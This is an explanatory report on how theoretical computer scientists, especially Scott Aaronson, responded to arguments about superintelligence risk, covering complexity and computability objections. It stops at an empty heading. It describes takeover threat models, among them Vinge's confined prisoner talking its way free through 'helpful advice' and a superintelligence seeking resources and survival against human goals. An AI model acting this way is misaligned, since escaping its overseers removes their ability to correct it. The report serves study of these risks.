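# How theoretical computer scientists received arguments about superintelligence risk

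## Who are theoretical computer scientists, and what argument were they asked to judge?

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time, memory or communication they need to do it. Since the mid-2000s, theoretical computer scientists have had to respond to an argument, mostly from outside the field, that a machine able to improve itself could become a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and that humanity might then lose control of its own future. Many objections to this argument borrow results from theoretical computer science, so this section explains the field's basic vocabulary before the argument itself.

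### What the field studies

ACM SIGACT, the field's main professional body, describes the subject as "the formal analysis of efficient computation and computational processes". Several branches are especially relevant to the superintelligence debate. Researchers in algorithms look for fast ways to solve problems. Complexity theorists study how and why limits on time and memory inhibit algorithms, according to the University of Toronto's *Theoretical Computer Science* page. Computability theory concerns problems that no program can solve even with unlimited time. Cryptographers build codes that stay secure as long as certain problems are hard, and learning theorists study how much data and computation a program needs to learn a rule from examples.

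Machine learning is one of fifteen topics on SIGACT's list, but most machine learning research uses different methods from theoretical computer science. A theorist defines a model of computation exactly and proves a theorem about it. A machine learning researcher typically trains a system on data, measures how well it does, and keeps a method that works even when nobody can explain why. Today's language models came mainly from this kind of research.

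### The terms the debate depends on

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor whenever n grows by one, as 2ⁿ does. The difference is small at n = 10, where n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 but 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to complete that many. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

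P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. An example is whether a road map contains a route of at most 100 kilometres between two towns. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference between solving and checking with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. The mathematical version of this example allows grids of any size. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it was still open on 28 November 2026. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ.

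Many now expect a proof of P ≠ NP sooner than they once did. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-found proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained that the proofs show that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The number they prove necessary is still less than exponential. Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far".

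A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, so none exists unless P = NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, where each clause of the formula has three variables. For example, making x and z true satisfies both clauses of "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)". A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible settings, and nobody has published a polynomial-time method that always finds a satisfying one when one exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP which holds that 3-SAT needs exponential time, was disproved in October 2026.

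NP-hardness is a worst-case statement about the hardest inputs of each size, so it does not directly show how hard typical inputs are. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalled a cartoon from a classic 1979 textbook in which an employee who cannot find a fast algorithm tells the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists cannot either. The implied advice was to give up, which Fortnow no longer teaches because modern tools often solve or closely approximate practical cases of satisfiability, route planning and similar problems.

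Most results in the field are also asymptotic, meaning they describe how the resources a computation needs grow as inputs grow without limit, and ignore constant factors and small inputs. The usual school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In autumn 2026, as Aaronson reported, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. But if a method with that exponent had a constant factor of a trillion, it would beat the school method only on matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, which no computer could store. For the same reason, a proof that P = NP might not help anyone break codes.

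Undecidability is a stricter limit than any of these. A problem is undecidable if no program solves it for all inputs, however much time it has. Alan Turing gave an example in 1936, the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Another is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians proved undecidable in the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in a post on OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, included a proof that the problem is also undecidable for solutions in fractions. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every case, but particular cases can still be easy. For example, x + 3 = 5 has a whole-number solution, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself forever will not stop.

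### The argument in five premises

Different writers give different versions of the superintelligence argument. Most of them need something like the following:

1. Human-level AI is possible: a machine can match people across most intellectual work.
2. Such a system can do AI research, since AI research is itself intellectual work.
3. Improvements compound. Each better system helps to make the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If it runs fast enough to carry machines far past human ability in a short time, the result is an intelligence explosion.
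4. The resulting system has goals that may differ from ours. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, may fail.
5. Greater intelligence brings power over the outcome, so that where the system's goals and ours conflict, the system's prevail.

The first three premises are about capability and the last two are about danger. A critic who refutes only premise 3 removes the reason to expect superintelligence suddenly, and with it the fear that people would have no time to notice and correct a mistake. But superintelligence could still arrive slowly, through decades of ordinary research, and premises 4 and 5 would apply to it all the same.

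### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a statistician on Turing's wartime codebreaking team, had made most of this argument by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a better-known 1965 paper, Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but the argument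 does not depend on the date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, questioned the proviso about docility, arguing that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge used "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of human affairs stop working. He first published on the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In a fuller statement, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

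Vinge argued for premise 5 with a thought experiment about confinement. A person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. Vinge also thought that rules built into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it weaker than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Although one of the argument's main proponents, Vinge also raised an early objection to premises 2 and 3. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people supposed, engineers might be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and progress would level off.

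Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which relied heavily on long exponential trends in computing. Aaronson answered Kurzweil's version in 2008.

In the same year, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in a long series of blog posts whether AI would "foom", meaning improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and asked why anyone should find the AI story more plausible. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team, which pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s in order to use better tools to build better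 tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and that this feedback was too weak in Engelbart's case. Yudkowsky also treated premises 4 and 5 as separate, because he thought a mind more powerful than any other could still be "Friendly" if its final values were benevolent.

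Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard book-length form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defended premise 4 by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For premise 5, he argued that systems with very different final goals would still have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For premise 3, he offered a growth model that the philosopher David Thorstad singled out for criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. By comparison, a quantity that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The argument therefore depends heavily on an assumption about growth rates, which Thorstad considers badly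 undersupported.

### Were theorists the right people to ask?

Theorists were a sensible group to ask. Their field's central question has been about replacing human thought from the start. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 retells the letter in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). In 1971 Stephen Cook's work turned Gödel's idea into the P versus NP problem. Theorists also know which limits apply to every possible computer, including one much smarter than its designers, and cryptographers have long experience reasoning about an opponent whose strategy they cannot foresee.

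But this expertise has gaps. A theorem needs an exact definition of the problem, and nobody has one for "intelligence" or "doing AI research". Worst-case and asymptotic results may reveal little about the particular inputs a real machine receives. Neural networks are also hard for the field to study. Fortnow observed that people used to know how most well-designed programs worked, but with neural networks they can mostly only observe the inputs and outputs. Much of the argument is also about other subjects. Economists study whether research gets harder as it advances, and Thorstad argues against premise 3 partly with figures on drug discovery and crop yields. Whether a clever machine could outmanoeuvre governments is at least as much a question about politics as about computation.

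The objections that come up most often line up with the premises as follows.

| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Undecidability and Gödel's incompleteness theorems put human thought beyond any machine | 1 |
| Designing a better mind is an NP-hard problem, so each step costs far more than the last | 2 and 3 |
| Ideas get harder to find, so self-improvement slows down | 3 |
| Builders can specify, train or verify the goals they want | 4 |
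| The world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to yield much control | 5 |

The second objection is only as strong as the hardness conjectures it relies on. Some writers instead cite undecidability as a reason to worry more about premise 4, because no program can verify the behaviour of every other program.

### Who counts as a theorist

In this report, a theorist is someone whose main research is or was in theoretical computer science. This definition includes people who have since moved towards AI. Boaz Barak, for example, made his career in complexity theory and cryptography but now teaches AI safety, and Harvard's *Fall 2026* course page (2026) lists two sessions on recursive self-improvement. The definition excludes machine learning researchers, even eminent ones, and most of the people who built the argument. Yudkowsky is excluded, although the foreword to the Hanson and Yudkowsky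 volume calls him an "AI theorist".

One early proponent, Ray Solomonoff, can fairly be called a theoretical computer scientist. He was a founder of algorithmic information theory and published a model of runaway machine intelligence in 1985, so the idea was never wholly foreign to the field. This report also includes people from other disciplines whose arguments about complexity shaped the debate, but it labels them outsiders because their opinions are not evidence of what theorists thought.

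## What did theorists say when the argument first reached them?

The superintelligence argument had little academic standing in the mid-2000s. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, most people told him to come back once anyone "besides random Internet crackpots" believed it. Aaronson, then a young professor at MIT, was one theorist who did answer the argument at length. He had spent two years reading *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. He published the post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) a week after reading Kurzweil's book.

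Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and live forever, so Aaronson's reply is mostly about whether a wonderful future is close. It barely discusses premise 4, that a superintelligence might have goals unlike ours.

### What Aaronson accepted

Aaronson shared Kurzweil's values. He wrote that he would probably hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that freed the world from loneliness, disease and death, and he saw nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. He also thought machines that pressed for their rights with "originality, humor, and wit" ought to get them. If they then made people obsolete, he would "salute our new overlords". When a commenter suggested that people would try to stay in power instead, Aaronson answered that they would be wrong to. He was picturing machines that deserve to inherit the world,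 while the risk argument is about machines that might take it over in pursuit of a goal nobody would endorse.

He also accepted that the singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humanity lasted long enough. His one objection in principle was to the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, since any universal computer can simulate any other. His other disagreement was about timing, as he was not convinced that the singularity would happen before 2300.

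### Five reasons for working on something else

Aaronson's most important reason was that much easier questions were still unanswered, which was also his reason for not spending his life on P versus NP. He wrote that theorists get used to stating a problem exactly and knowing what would count as a solution, but having no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody has to answer first, and to hedge when anyone asks how long the original will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the best of their predecessors could say little about how far away the proofs were. This is sensible advice for choosing a research problem, but it is less reassuring about a possible danger, which might be close even if nobody can tell how far away it is.

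Next, he argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover that it was the wrong goal. He did not claim to know what might discredit mind uploading, and he applied the same doubt to quantum computers, his own subject. He asked for any forecast of the twenty-first century from before 1950 that did not now seem mostly quaint. A commenter offered an 1889 novel by a former prime minister of New Zealand, in which women held many of the highest offices, air travel was universal and journalists filed copy by "noiseless telegraph". His argument applies to things people are trying to achieve, so it gives little comfort about an accident, which can happen whether or not anyone was right to want the technology.

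Aaronson's third point was comparative advantage. He thought there was relatively little worth saying about the singularity, and that other people were already saying it well. He didn't object to a few people devoting their lives to it, as others perhaps should to asteroid collisions, but he thought their work reduced the need for everyone else to join in. This argument holds only if enough capable people have taken up the subject.

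His fourth reason was the Doomsday Argument, which concerns when in history a person should expect to live. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If the eventual total is 200 billion, someone alive today comes about halfway through. If it is 100 trillion, that person is among the first 0.1%, which would be surprising, so proponents take our place in history as evidence for the smaller total. Aaronson imagined civilisations that grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die. If such a population doubled every generation, about half of everyone who ever lived would belong to the last generation. A typical person would then live in an advanced society close to catastrophe, as Aaronson thought he did.

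After considering the rebuttals, Aaronson kept only "a certain check on futurian optimism". The argument counts against a long future full of people, but not against superintelligence itself, since a machine that wiped out humanity in the next century would fit the argument very well. It also counts against a long future full of machines if they should be counted along with people. Aaronson thought they probably should, because he saw them as minds like ours that ran faster. Michael Vassar, who later became president of Yudkowsky's institute, replied in the comments that the future might instead hold a few extremely large minds.

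Aaronson's last reason was his own experience of AI research. At 12 he had tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test and obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but he got stuck on the part that had to understand a question and produce an intelligent answer. He programmed football-playing robots at Cornell, and at Berkeley he started in machine learning before moving to quantum computing. The field seemed to him to be making exciting progress but to have a very long way to go. He saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia".

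After Vassar criticised the estimate, Aaronson restored a caveat from his first draft about "the obvious potential for black swans", meaning surprises that change the whole question, and added that it was far from safe to assume there would be none. Even with this caveat, the estimate is the weakest part of the post. Aaronson had just explained why theorists avoid such estimates, and he could not tell from a few years of robot football and machine learning whether to expect decades or millennia, and he later abandoned the estimate.

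In the comments he gave further reasons for pessimism. He predicted less technological change in the twenty-first century than in the twentieth. He argued that ordinary American life had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, and that individual processor cores had more or less stopped getting faster. Future gains would have to come from running many processors in parallel, which has diminishing returns on many problems.

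### The replies from Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky answered in the fourth comment, accusing Aaronson of confusing ignorance of how to build AI with "positive knowledge of its difficulty and temporal distance". He wrote that people know what it takes to build a star from hydrogen, so they know a clever shortcut is unlikely. But nobody understands AI that well, he argued, and an unsolved problem will feel very hard whether its solution is five years away or a hundred. He thought flight and atomic energy had both looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off.

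Aaronson disputed the history. He thought the physicists of the 1930s soon understood that a bomb was feasible but would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. Vassar replied, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, that as late as 1939 most physicists had thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible, and that Enrico Fermi was among those who resisted the idea. Fermi's team produced a chain reaction in December 1942. If Vassar's account is right, the example supports Yudkowsky.

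Aaronson thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. A commenter, William Newman, argued that the number of keys was limited. He said that designing a machine that learns as well as a baby should be no more complicated than designing Unix, judging by how few genes control the layout of a baby's brain. Engineers had designed Unix about a decade after affordable hardware arrived. Yudkowsky's position was also less simple than the phrase suggests. Under a later post by Aaronson (2012), a commenter protested that Yudkowsky "doesn't think AI has or needs" a single key.

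Yudkowsky was right that AI seeming hard to build is poor evidence about when it will arrive, but that doesn't show AI was near. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts' predictions varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Aaronson at least didn't follow that pattern, but his guess had no better basis.

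Hanson, in *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), agreed with much of Aaronson's post, including that hand-coded AI looked very hard and far off. But he expected AI to arrive through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer. This would not require anyone to find Aaronson's million keys, and Hanson thought it likely within half a century or so. He complained that people planning for poverty, population or the environment left this possibility out, and that almost no good academics studied it because most thought it "much too silly". He suggested that Aaronson could help most by changing that perception, not by building AIs.

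One reader of Hanson's post called Aaronson's case "suspiciously kitchen sink", a collection of unrelated reasons that all suited a wish for the singularity not to happen yet. The criticism is partly fair, because only Aaronson's experience of AI research and, to some extent, the unanswered easier questions bear on when AI will arrive. His other reasons are about whether its arrival would be good or whether he personally should work on it.

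### Impossible, far off, or not my job

A theorist who does not worry about superintelligence may think that it is impossible, that it is far off, or that somebody else should deal with it. These views are easy to confuse, but they need different rebuttals. New evidence about the pace of AI would rebut the view that superintelligence is far off, but would not by itself give a complexity theorist anything useful to do.

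Aaronson told Vassar, "I said the Singularity is far, not physically impossible." He came closest to calling it impossible in an 85-page essay of 2013, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, which explored ways the physical world might prevent anyone from copying a human mind as easily as a computer program. If such limits exist, they would be a problem for Hanson's brain emulations, but they would not stop anyone from building another kind of intelligent machine.

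Aaronson thought the singularity was far off, but he also doubted that early work would help. When a commenter asked whether anyone could prepare for it, he replied that if it was centuries away, nobody could know whether preparations would do more harm than good. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that the timing was uncertain and that people would get no second chance if the first superintelligence had the wrong goals. Aaronson said he understood the argument, but questioned how much thinking about it "at such an early stage" would help. Nesov answered that nobody knew it was an early stage.

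The same two doubts came up the following year, when Aaronson and Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation about the singularity and the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009), Aaronson called these questions "pretty important". He thought it would be sensible to be as obsessed with the singularity as Yudkowsky was if one believed that it was near and that present actions had a real chance of affecting it in predictable ways, but he did not regard those beliefs as settled. He also defended Yudkowsky against a commenter who found him condescending, pointing out that people explaining evolution to a creationist sound much the same. According to one viewer, Aaronson had objected during the conversation that nine people in a basement could not build a safe superintelligence, because science does not usually progress that way.

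Another commenter asked what human intelligence does that computers could not do and were unlikely to do in the next twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." Language models could write such comments well before the twenty years were up.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson said he had considered the problem important but had seen no research programme for tackling it. His comments from 2008 and 2009 support this, but his explanation omits how heavily he had also relied on the belief that AI was centuries away.

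### How many other theorists spoke up

Aaronson's opinions are a poor guide to what his colleagues thought, because unusually for a theorist he had worked in AI, read the blogs where the argument was developing and enjoyed debating its proponents in public. At least one prominent colleague expected much faster progress than he did. Moshe Vardi, a logician and the editor-in-chief of a leading computer science magazine, predicted that machines would be able to do a very large share of human work by 2045. *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, listed Vardi among that month's forecasters. His forecast did not address whether machines would escape human control.

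Most of the other expert opinion from these years came from AI researchers. Surveys summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a study guide to Bostrom's book, gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist and self-described sceptic, questioned experts about AI risk in 2011 and 2012. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, reported that two of them, the AI researchers John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson, had helped to "dispel some concerns and misconceptions". Because neither was answering as a theorist, their answers are weak evidence of what theorists thought.

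MIRI also interviewed Aaronson, but the five questions Muehlhauser asked in *Scott Aaronson on Philosophical Progress* (2013) were about philosophy, not AI risk. Aaronson's answers still help to explain his attitude. He thought people make progress on a very large question by replacing it with a smaller one that captures part of what they wanted to know and is precise enough to show which theorems or experiments would count as progress. His example was the question of why simple explanations tend to predict well. Learning theorists have defined simplicity exactly and proved that, under certain assumptions, simple explanations do predict well.

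### Yudkowsky's talk at MIT

In October 2013, Yudkowsky gave a talk at MIT on some smaller questions of this kind, at Aaronson's invitation. More than 200 people came. Aaronson called the talk "basically excellent" in the comments on *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago* (2013).

Yudkowsky first discussed the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In his version the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program cooperates exactly when it can find a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, although the reasoning looks circular. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that if a system can prove "if S is provable,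 then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. Here S is the statement that both copies cooperate. The system can prove the conditional because a proof of S would make both copies cooperate, so S is provable and they cooperate.

The second part of the talk dealt more directly with self-improvement. Suppose a program writes a successor and tries to prove that the successor will do nothing bad. It can do this if it reasons from stronger axioms than the successor, because it can then prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system of this kind from proving its own soundness. A program therefore has trouble proving that a successor as strong as itself is safe, let alone a stronger one. Yudkowsky described some ways around the obstacle but was not satisfied with them. A commenter asked whether such checks could finish in a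 reasonable time, and Aaronson said the talk had not really dealt with that. He guessed that Yudkowsky would first want to know how to do them with unlimited time.

Yudkowsky never told the audience why he cared about these problems. Aaronson knew Yudkowsky thought the fate of the universe might depend on what looked to others like "fun and interesting logic puzzles", and would have liked him to explain the connection. Several of Aaronson's colleagues enjoyed the results while "neither knowing nor caring about the ideology" behind them.

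Aaronson was still sceptical. He granted that the conclusions followed from their premises, but he did not accept those premises. One was that AI had gone "from zero to lizard-level in a mere half-century", so that dog-level, monkey-level and human-level AI might come quickly. During the visit the two men hardly discussed AI. They argued mostly about quantum mechanics, probability and the rules of rational belief, because Yudkowsky thought they had to agree on those first.

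## Does computability theory set a ceiling on machine intelligence?

Writers have drawn two conclusions about superintelligence from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute with unlimited time and memory. Some argue that machines cannot be qualitatively smarter than people, because people can already compute anything a machine can. Others argue that nobody could guarantee a superintelligence was safe, because no program can predict what every other program will do.

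### Aaronson's universality argument

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, and the only difference is speed. He called this "a ceiling to computational expressive power". A finite automaton, a simple computer with a fixed amount of memory, is below the threshold and cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match up. A Turing machine can, because it has an unlimited tape to write on. Aaronson compared the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs to the mistake of expecting a third kind of computer, as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata.

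People seem to be above the threshold for universal computation. Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine, one that can run any program. Such a person could work through an AI's program step by step. Aaronson wrote that if the AI thought ten thousand times faster than we do, we could still understand history by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

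In 2012 he stated the idea more exactly, conjecturing that for every AI that could physically exist, there is a number k such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He allowed that k might be about 10²⁰. A person would then need about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe, to follow one second of the AI's thinking.

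The claim that no physical machine can compute more than a Turing machine is a hypothesis about physics, so nobody can prove it as a theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) gave the usual grounds for believing it. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs every physical system. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. An intelligent machine might therefore find more efficient ways to compute things, but it could compute only what Turing machines can.

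### What speed is worth

This defence of universality depends on ignoring time. An AI running at 10¹⁵ steps a second could do a calculation in one second that a person, at one step a second, would need about 32 million years to follow. In 80 years without sleep, that person would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a single processor doing a billion steps a second completes in 2.5 seconds.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some problems can be solved within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n², where n is the length of the input. The proof uses a program that reads the text of another program, runs it on that same text for about n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. This takes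 fewer than n³ steps. No program that keeps to n² steps can solve the same problem, because when given its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

That problem is artificial, but the theorem also has consequences for natural ones. Theorists use it to prove that no polynomial-time method can pick the winner from every position in chess generalized to boards of any size. The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not identify any particular task that an AI could do and a person could not. But it does show that greater speed alone can make more problems solvable when time is limited, as it always is for people.

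Memory raises a similar difficulty. The physicist David Deutsch makes an argument much like Aaronson's, and a contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite memories, and nobody can wipe and reload a brain, so some theories may be too large for anyone to hold in mind. AIs are finite too, but their limits may be much looser.

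Complexity theorists are used to thinking this way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson himself wrote that to people in his field the work of Gödel and Turing may look like "just a warmup". Later questions were mostly about what computers can do with limited resources, which the universality argument doesn't address.

In Aaronson's defence, understanding a result can take far less work than finding it. If an AI spends 10¹⁵ steps looking for a proof and the proof is ten pages long, a mathematician can check it in a few days. This applies only when the AI's conclusion comes with a short justification, which a plan for winning an election or designing a drug usually lacks.

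### The dog that could do calculus

One reader of Aaronson's 2012 conjecture suggested that the argument might prove too much. An immortal, high-speed and well-trained dog could simulate Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus. By Aaronson's reasoning, the dog would be able to understand integral calculus.

A dog could plausibly learn the rules of a universal Turing machine. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with only 22 instructions, each specifying what to write and which way to move when the machine reads a certain symbol in a certain state. Trained dogs can learn more commands than that. If crossing the threshold only takes following a short list of rules for long enough, then a dog can cross it too, and people are no longer "beyond" dogs in Aaronson's sense.

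The argument's weak step is from simulating an AI to understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, a position Aaronson considered a "philosophical dead-end". But even someone who thinks the person, rule book and notes together understand Chinese can agree that the person alone doesn't. Similarly, someone who spent 32 million years carrying out an AI's steps might have no idea what the AI was doing.

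Aaronson could answer that people, unlike dogs, can form explanations. That may well be true, but it is a claim about psychology, and no theorem in computability theory supports it.

Even if he was right that people could understand any AI if it were slowed down, that would not make them any safer from it. Vinge's prisoner escaped from jailers who differed from him only in speed. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than people would do about 27 years of human thinking in a day, and the universality argument gives no reason to expect its goals to match ours.

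Universality also removes one possible obstacle to self-improvement. When Kruel asked in 2012 whether complexity theory ruled out an intelligence explosion, Aaronson replied that he didn't see how any barriers could come from computability or complexity. Simple programs can rewrite their own code, copy themselves, run programs far more complicated than themselves, and generate new ones. The limits he could identify were physical. Current physics suggests that no AI could ever have more than about 10¹²² qubits, the basic units of quantum information, but that limit is too high to keep a machine from outthinking people.

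### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some problems are beyond every computer, however fast. Turing proved that one of them is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program P, uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H predicts that P stops, and stops if H predicts that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem.

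In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers properties of a program's input-output behaviour, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no method can correctly sort all programs by whether they have it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length. It also doesn't rule out answering the question for a particular program, as Fox emphasised.

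### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

These limits apply to machines as much as to people. Jiří Wiedermann, a theorist at the Czech Academy of Sciences, used them to argue against superintelligence in a 2012 journal article, which was unusual for someone in the field. He restated part of the argument in *Answering Curious Questions about Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Wiedermann thought a Turing machine was a poor model of a mind, because minds interact with their surroundings, evolve over generations and have no fixed end. He instead modelled a mind as an endless sequence of finite automata, in which each one takes over from the last and keeps some of its states, as a new generation inherits from the previous one. There may be no algorithm that generates the sequence, because evolution and the environment can change a mind in ways that follow no program. Such a sequence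 can therefore do things that no Turing machine can. Among these systems, there are infinitely many levels of power above the human level.

Wiedermann added, however, that the extra power "cannot be harnessed for practical purposes", because nobody knows how to obtain the uncomputable information it requires. He then proposed an upper bound on human-level intelligence, a class of problems called Σ₂. Each of these problems involves deciding whether there is an x such that P(x, y) holds for every y, where a program can check P for any given x and y. One example is whether there is a number beyond which no two primes differ by two.

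Wiedermann illustrated the class with a machine that never stops and whose states are either red or green. The answer is yes if, from some point on, the machine stays green. Such a machine can solve the halting problem in a sense, by running a program in red and turning green if the program stops. But watching it stay red, for however long, doesn't show whether it will ever turn green, so an observer never gets a reliable "no".

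Wiedermann argued, against Kurzweil, that exponential growth in computing power would not get machines past these limits. His example was the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it stops. The answer is 47,176,870 steps for five states and more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ for six, and the answers eventually grow faster than any function a program can compute. Wiedermann concluded that machines would never be able to solve any kind of problem that people cannot solve even in principle.

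The argument is not strong. Wiedermann's bound on human intelligence is a thesis that he could not prove, because human-level intelligence has no formal definition. The thesis relies partly on the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that for any given formal system, mathematicians can see the truth of statements that the system cannot prove, so human thought must go beyond computation. If Penrose were right, premise 1 would fail for ordinary computers. But Wiedermann had a simpler explanation, that mathematicians search for ways to combine earlier results and succeed for some theorems but not others. A computer can search like this too. The idea that minds exceed Turing machines also conflicts with the physical reasoning that Fox described.

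Wiedermann was arguing against a much stronger kind of superintelligence than the one people worry about. The risk argument doesn't require a machine to solve the halting problem. Wiedermann himself expected future machines to solve the problems that people can solve, but much faster and more reliably.

### The perfect harm detector

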